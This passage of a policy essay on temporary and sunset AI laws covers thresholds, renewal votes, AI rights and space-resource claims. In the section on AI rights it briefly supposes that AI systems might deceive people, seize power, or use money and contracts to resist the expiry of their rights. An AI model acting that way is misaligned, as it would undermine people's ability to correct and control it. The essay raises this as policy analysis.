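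He thinks legislators can solve these problems by writing clear criteria into the law at the start and having independent researchers judge the results. He suggests the AI centres at American law schools could do this evaluation. Opponents of state AI laws might then accept more of them, because each would be a real experiment.

This would improve on Utah's arrangement, where the office reports on its own work, but the law schools would need to be actually independent. The FRONTIER Act would make its outside auditors disclose who funds them and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A legislature could ask the same of researchers who evaluate a law. Clear criteria would be easier to write for a licensing office, which can count applications and delays, than for a law meant to prevent disasters that may never happen.

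Frazier also recommends "sunrise clauses", under which a statute takes effect only after the regulator has shown that it can enforce the law. California's privacy agency, for example, fell behind on writing its rules, and a court postponed their enforcement.

LawAI (2026) describes a related idea from two writers who usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, called an "automatability trigger". Under it, a safety law would take effect only once AI had made the law cheap to obey. Their example is a law restricting the export of AI models with certain dangerous abilities. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could identify such models with error rates of no more than 1 per cent, for no more than $10,000 a model. People who want regulation would agree to wait, and those who fear it would commit to accepting it later.

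The trigger has the same weakness as the expert panels in MacAskill's plans, since someone has to declare that the event has happened. The writers concede that their text does not force the secretary to make the determination, so an administration that disliked the law could delay it well beyond what Congress intended. The trigger also sets only when the law starts, and the law could still become outdated and need an expiry date.

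### The danger of losing safety rules

Independent evaluators can tell legislators whether a law works, but legislators who oppose it can still vote against renewal. Suppose a review finds that the imagined AI licensing agency has prevented several serious accidents. Companies that dislike the agency could still persuade one chamber or the president to refuse renewal. The finding would make a refusal more embarrassing, and perhaps that would be enough to secure renewal, but the clause doesn't guarantee it.

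Winter and Bullock use the figure of 27 laws in a year to show how hard it would be to undo a ban on state regulation. Anyone trying to renew a federal safety law would face the same difficulty and would also have to meet a deadline.

No AI law has yet properly tested whether legislators will renew a law that is due to expire. The Utah legislature extended its act, but companies benefit from the office that grants waivers and have little reason to want it gone. New York's limits bind state agencies, not AI developers. A better test would be whether legislators renew a law that costs developers money when no recent accident has reminded them why they passed it.

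Supporters of expiry dates can answer that permanent safety laws also fail, but less visibly. A law can stay in force for decades while the technology it was written for disappears, and companies then comply with requirements that protect nobody. This is a good reason to change such laws in time, but an expiry date is only one way to do that.

### Permanent laws that officials must update

The main alternative is to make the law permanent and give someone a duty to keep it current. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) recommended this to a working group advising California's governor on regulating advanced AI. They call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because without it a law may soon stop covering the systems legislators had in mind, or may keep covering systems that have turned out to be harmless.

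California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Apart from an adjustment for inflation, changing that threshold would have required another bill. Winter and Bullock note that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underneath it. That figure leaves out the further training that produced R1, but the total would have had to be many times higher to reach the threshold.

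An expiry date would not have helped much here. Even a three-year term would have left the threshold out of date for more than two years, whereas a regulator with the power to change it could have begun revising it within weeks.

Weil and colleagues name three common worries about giving officials this power: that companies will face sudden changes, that the agency will extend the law far beyond its original purpose, and that it will lack the expertise to do the job. They suggest reviews on a fixed schedule, a named body with enough staff and data, and a clause that limits later changes by stating the law's purpose. A law about extreme risks could, for instance, allow only updates that cover the most advanced models, so that officials could not use it to regulate everyday chatbots.

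Winter and Bullock accept that agencies are less accountable to voters than legislatures. They also think the cost threshold in SB 1047 was probably meant to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them. A power to change the threshold would have weakened that reassurance and perhaps lost the bill some votes.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, shows how such a compromise can go wrong. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it avoids one measurement problem by counting whole-number as well as floating-point arithmetic. An official would have to review this threshold at least every two years and publish the conclusion, but could raise it and not lower it. The official could therefore exempt models that had proved harmless, but a dangerous model below the threshold would stay outside the law until Congress acted.

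Better algorithms could quickly make the threshold too high. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, then by the first two-year review a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth of the original amount. The bill requires the official to set the threshold so that it covers models that present a catastrophic risk, and to account for better algorithms. An official who can only raise the threshold might be unable to comply.

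The EU gave its Commission broader powers to update the AI Act, but those powers don't cover some of the Act's basic choices. Winter and Bullock point to the decision to regulate models instead of the companies that make them. This approach has already caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one with its own duties, but the Commission cannot replace it through a delegated act.

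Updating therefore works best for details such as thresholds and lists. It does not require anyone to consider whether the law should exist, and an agency is unlikely to conclude that its own work is unnecessary. An expiry date requires legislators to consider that question, but a good law may end because they fail to answer it in time. A law could combine the two, with officials updating the imagined agency's licensing thresholds every year and legislators voting every 12 years on whether to keep the agency.

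Winter and Bullock's general strategy of "radical optionality" gives some guidance on which provisions should expire. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building up the knowledge and staff to regulate well later. On this reasoning, a duty to report safety incidents should stay in force because it gives later governments more information to act on, while a ban on state laws should expire because it removes options. By the same reasoning, the June draft was right to put an expiry date on its ban, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors should have kept one for the narrower pre-emption that replaced it.

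## Actions that outlast a temporary law: AI rights and space resources

If Congress had banned state AI laws for three years, the states could have passed new ones in the fourth. By then companies might have released systems that the states would have stopped, and other people would have built businesses on them. Legislators regain their legal options when a temporary law expires, but the expiry does not return property to its earlier owners or dismantle what people have built. Those who gained from the law will also have had time to organise in its defence.

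This matters a great deal for AI rights and space resources, where people could do things while a temporary law is in force that no later legislature could undo. MacAskill finds temporary commitments most compelling for these two subjects.

### What remains after a law ends

Fagan (2013), in *After the sunset*, argues that a temporary law's effects can continue after it expires, whereas earlier research assumed that they stop. People may keep obeying a rule that nobody enforces any more, and organisations may keep behaving as they did under the law. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a summary of Fagan's thesis, adds that a temporary law can change social norms, and reports "qualified support" for this theory from a study of 1,025 bills in Congress. But records of bills can't show how people behaved after a law ended, so that evidence has to come from places where a law has expired.

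Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2014), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, studied a ban on smoking in bars in Champaign, a university city in Illinois. The ban began on 31 January 2007 and was not meant to be temporary, but its opponents won seats on the city council and repealed it on 15 May. Every bar had allowed smoking before the ban. After the repeal, 20 of the 50 bars observed stayed smoke-free.

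Ginsburg and colleagues think that a town's bars can settle into either of two stable patterns. While every bar allows smoking, an owner can picture the smokers who would leave after a change, but has never met the non-smokers who might come. After a ban, the owner knows the non-smoking regulars and worries about losing them instead. A temporary ban could therefore move a town from one pattern to the other, and the new pattern would need no enforcement. On this theory, nobody can tell whether the law has worked until it lapses, but sunset reviewers report while it is still in force.

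Champaign is weak evidence that a short-lived ban changes habits lastingly, because the coming state ban and the cost of switching back explain at least as well why owners stayed smoke-free. Two weeks before the repeal, the Illinois House had passed a statewide ban due to start in January 2008, so an owner who allowed smoking again might have had less than eight months to recover the cost. Some owners gave this as their reason for staying smoke-free. Others said they had come to prefer the cleaner air, or did not want to pay to reinstall air purifiers. Ginsburg and colleagues also note that people can take about two years to adapt to new conditions, and Champaign's ban lasted three and a half months.

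From January to July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre, and traffic fell by 22 per cent. Ginsburg and colleagues report that traffic rose close to its old level when the trial ended. Drivers didn't have to reinstall anything to return to their old habits. A temporary law probably has more lasting effects when people have spent money to comply with it.

A temporary law can also create a group that wants to keep it. When Malaya was preparing for independence in 1957, a British commission recommended reserving some public service posts, business licences and scholarships for Malays, who were much poorer than the Chinese and Indian minorities. It suggested ending these preferences after 15 years. They were still largely in place when Ginsburg and colleagues wrote, more than half a century later. Malays were a narrow majority of the population, so they were well placed to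 keep the preferences.

### A temporary grant of rights to AI systems

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss several kinds of rights that AI systems might have. Some would protect their welfare, such as a right not to be tortured. Others would let them earn wages, own property, make contracts or vote.

If the welfare rights lapsed, there would be little to sort out, because developers could resume whatever the law had forbidden. A lapse of property rights would be harder to sort out. Suppose a country lets AI systems own property for five years, and in the second year an AI system buys an office with its earnings and lets it to a dentist on a ten-year lease. When the law lapses three years later, the AI system can no longer own the office, which leaves the dentist without a landlord and with seven years left on the lease.

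A company that is closing down pays its creditors and passes what remains to its shareholders. The law could treat the AI the same way, but an AI that owned itself would have no shareholders. If the office went to the developer that trained the AI, the developer would profit from a lapse and would lobby for one. If the AI kept the office, the grant would continue in practice for every system that had bought property before the lapse, and AI systems would rush to buy in the last year. It would be safer for a trustee to hold the property and honour the lease until the legislature decided. This would protect the dentist and prevent both the AI and the developer from spending money from the property on influencing the decision.

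The AI systems might resist before their rights expire. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that granting them freedoms could reduce their incentive to deceive people and seize power, because they could pursue their goals openly. An expiry date would restore that incentive as it approached, and by then the systems would have money and contracts they could use to resist.

Votes would be the hardest right to take back. Suppose a country with 50 million human voters gives 10,000 AI systems the vote for four years, and their number grows 25-fold a year, in line with MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate. There would be 250,000 of them after one year, 6.25 million after two and 156 million after three. AI voters would outnumber humans before the renewal vote and could renew their own right to vote whatever the humans wanted. Even if the right lapsed, laws passed by the representatives they had elected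 would stay in force.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a rule of "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. The real winner might be a company that develops AI, since it could make millions of voters who all agreed with it, just as the dictator in MacAskill's essay for Forethought could create loyal citizens.

Drafters could limit AI votes to a tenth of the total, however many systems there were. Further copying would then add no voting power, but if all the AI systems voted for renewal, it would pass with the support of just over 44 per cent of human voters. Drafters could instead let only humans vote on renewal, but that would exclude AI systems, which may have moral standing, from a decision about their own rights.

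### A temporary refusal

Refusing rights for a fixed period is easier to reverse in law, because a legislature can grant them later without taking a vote or an office away from anyone. But if AI systems can suffer, nobody can undo what they suffer in the meantime. If the total time AI systems spend running grew 25-fold each year, about 96 per cent of their running time during a three-year refusal would fall in the third year. Reconsidering the refusal after two years could therefore prevent most of the suffering, even though two-thirds of the term would have passed.

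A refusal also strengthens the companies that benefit from it, because they keep everything their AI systems earn. In the essay published by Forethought, MacAskill worries that decision-makers will get used to owning AI systems and not want to stop. He also expects companies to train the systems not to ask for rights. At renewal, legislators would then hear from the owners and perhaps some human campaigners, but not from the AI systems.

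A law that refused AIs rights could leave later legislatures more options. It could require developers to keep the weights of systems they retire, because a developer can restart an AI from its stored weights with its memories intact. It could also require records of the work each system did, in case a later legislature ordered back pay.

These measures would not reduce suffering, which is a reason to grant AI systems some welfare protections early and leave property and voting rights until later. MacAskill warns that giving AI systems too many rights too soon could increase the risk that humans lose control. That risk comes mainly from rights that give the systems power, but welfare protections could also prohibit some methods of testing and controlling them.

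### Space resources

The case for a temporary ban over a temporary permission is stronger for space resources. An asteroid that nobody may claim for 20 years will still be there when the ban ends, and the main drawback is that its metal goes unused until then.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main existing rule, has no end date, though a country can leave it on a year's notice. It forbids countries to appropriate any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. It does not specify whether a company may own the resources it extracts. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens and companies own and sell resources they extract from asteroids, the Moon and other bodies. MacAskill notes that it is still unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. He also criticises the treaty's repeated phrase "the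 Moon and other celestial bodies" for making the other bodies sound like an afterthought, since those in the solar system alone hold vastly more resources than the Moon.

Suppose governments instead let anyone claim space resources for ten years and then banned new claims. A company that doubled its industry in space every year would have about a thousand times as much by the end of the term, and the ban would protect it from later competitors. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Those weapons are long obsolete, but Russia still draws much of its power from the land.

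Governments could grant leases instead of ownership, much like the usufruct in Jefferson's letter. A company could mine an asteroid and sell the metal during the term, but would have to give up the site at the end. It would keep the profits and the experience, so the lease would reduce its lead without removing it.

Leases would not work for spacecraft sent to other stars, because nobody could enforce them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe probes that travel at 99 per cent of the speed of light and reach the nearest ten star systems in about a decade. A radio order to turn back would travel only about one per cent faster than the probe. If the probe did not slow down, an order sent a year after launch would take 99 years to catch up. To reach the probe before it arrived at a star ten light years away, the order would have to leave Earth within about five weeks of launch.

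An order could still reach the probe after it arrived, and the permission could require every probe to obey such orders. But a company that wanted to keep a star would have reason to build a probe that ignored them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a star system may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, its first owners could hold it indefinitely, according to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. They might sell or give away some systems, but who owned each one would still depend heavily on who got there first.

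Shortening the permission might not help much either, because a company with enough energy could launch its probes before even a very short permission expired. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, humanity could reach about ten billion galaxies, and the minimum energy needed to send a one-kilogram probe to every one of them is less than the Sun emits in a minute. A company that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output could in principle launch them all within a day, though nobody is close to capturing that much.

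A temporary ban avoids all this until it ends. One of MacAskill's examples is a rule that no single country or company may harness most of the Sun's output, or claim most of the accessible star systems and galaxies, "this century". If governments had not agreed on another rule by the end of 2100, everyone would be free to start at the same moment, and whoever had spent the 2090s building probes would probably win.

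MacAskill's conditional rule would start once the space economy reached one per cent of the size of Earth's, which could be too late. Countries might accept the rule easily today, when few of them expect to be affected. But if the space economy doubled every year after reaching that threshold, it would match Earth's present economy in under seven years. The owners of the first one per cent would have plenty of money to fight the restrictions, and a probe launched before the rule started would already be on its way.

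A rule that applies from the first day is therefore better for travel beyond the solar system. MacAskill suggests, crediting the philosopher Toby Ord, that any new space law could require international agreement for such travel or for claims to resources there. Alternatively, the law could allow only missions that others had verified as scientific. MacAskill thinks this clause could pass without much opposition, which is plausible while no company has plans that it would stop.

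### Three questions for the drafter

Before giving a rule an end date, drafters should ask what the law will be if nobody renews it, whether people can later undo what they do while it is in force or after it lapses, and who will have more power at the renewal vote because of the rule.

The Champaign ban passes this test easily. Its repeal restored the earlier freedom to smoke in bars, bar owners could reverse their decisions for the price of ashtrays and air purifiers, and neither side gained votes. The council could have corrected a mistaken repeal the following month.

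The test is harder to pass when people can't undo their actions. When a permission is temporary, people act on it during its term, so drafters have to decide in advance what happens to anything acquired under it. When a prohibition is temporary, the damage starts the day after it lapses, and if people are then completely free to act, there may be nothing left to decide later. The table suggests how drafters could handle each case.

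| Temporary rule | What a simple lapse would do | A safer reversion |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems may own property | Leave their property without an owner | A trustee holds the property and honours existing contracts |
| AI systems have no rights | Leave their legal status undefined | Basic welfare protection, but no property or votes |
| Anyone may claim space resources | Stop new claims and protect the first claimants | Leases end and the sites return to common control |
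| Nobody may claim space resources | Start a race | Leases within the solar system become legal, but claims beyond it still need international agreement |

The rule in the second row lets owners of AI systems treat those systems as they like, even though it looks like a prohibition. Its safer reversion therefore adds a restriction, while the safer reversion for the ban on space claims removes some restrictions.

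Under the last row, part of the ban would never expire, which has two drawbacks. A country that liked the ban could reject every proposal for sharing the stars and lose nothing, and Jefferson would have objected to a rule that bound people forever. These drawbacks seem acceptable for the stars, which can wait another decade while governments negotiate. They would be much harder to justify for a complete refusal of AI rights, since any suffering would continue during the talks.

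The table leaves out votes for AI systems because a rule is unlikely to end if those who gain from it also control its renewal, and no reversion solves that problem. Before the first AI system received a vote, drafters would have to either settle who votes on renewal or treat the grant as permanent and decide on that basis.

### When a trial becomes the norm

A temporary rule may set the precedent that its drafters wanted to avoid. Suppose legislators allow companies to own AI systems for ten years, to leave the question open. By the time the law expires, banks will have lent money against those systems, and many voters will never have known any other rule. An expiry date also reduces opposition, as Fagan notes, so a rule that could not pass as a permanent law may pass as a temporary one. Fagan's thesis describes how legislators could then extend such a law repeatedly while public attitudes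 moved in its favour. The Israeli survey on interrogation methods found more support for extending a policy than for starting one.

The best reply is that doing nothing also sets a precedent. Without a new rule, companies will keep owning AI systems as they own other software, and space resources will probably go to whoever seizes them first. A temporary rule at least forces legislators to return to the question.

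Drafters can also require a supermajority to renew a temporary rule, which makes it harder for the rule to survive from habit. For example, Yale Law School planned a trial of holding its autumn exams in December instead of January. In *Extempore*, a reply to Ginsburg and colleagues, Ayres (2014) describes proposing that the new calendar continue only if two-thirds of the faculty voted for it, to offset people's bias towards whatever they are used to.

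Another method is to let the rule lapse before the vote, as Stockholm did. Its traffic charge ended on 31 July 2006, and residents voted on it that September, when they could compare the city with and without the charge. Opposition had reached 75 per cent at the start of the trial, but 52 per cent of voters chose to bring the charge back. The trial had probably changed some minds, and because the charge had already ended, voters were not simply keeping what they had.

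Both methods make a rule more likely to end, so they suit only rules whose lapse would do little harm. A two-thirds requirement would be a good test of whether people still wanted companies to own AI systems, as long as the reversion protected existing contracts. If renewing a ban on claiming other stars required the same majority, just over a third of voters could end it, and a vote to restore it might come too late once the first launches had happened.
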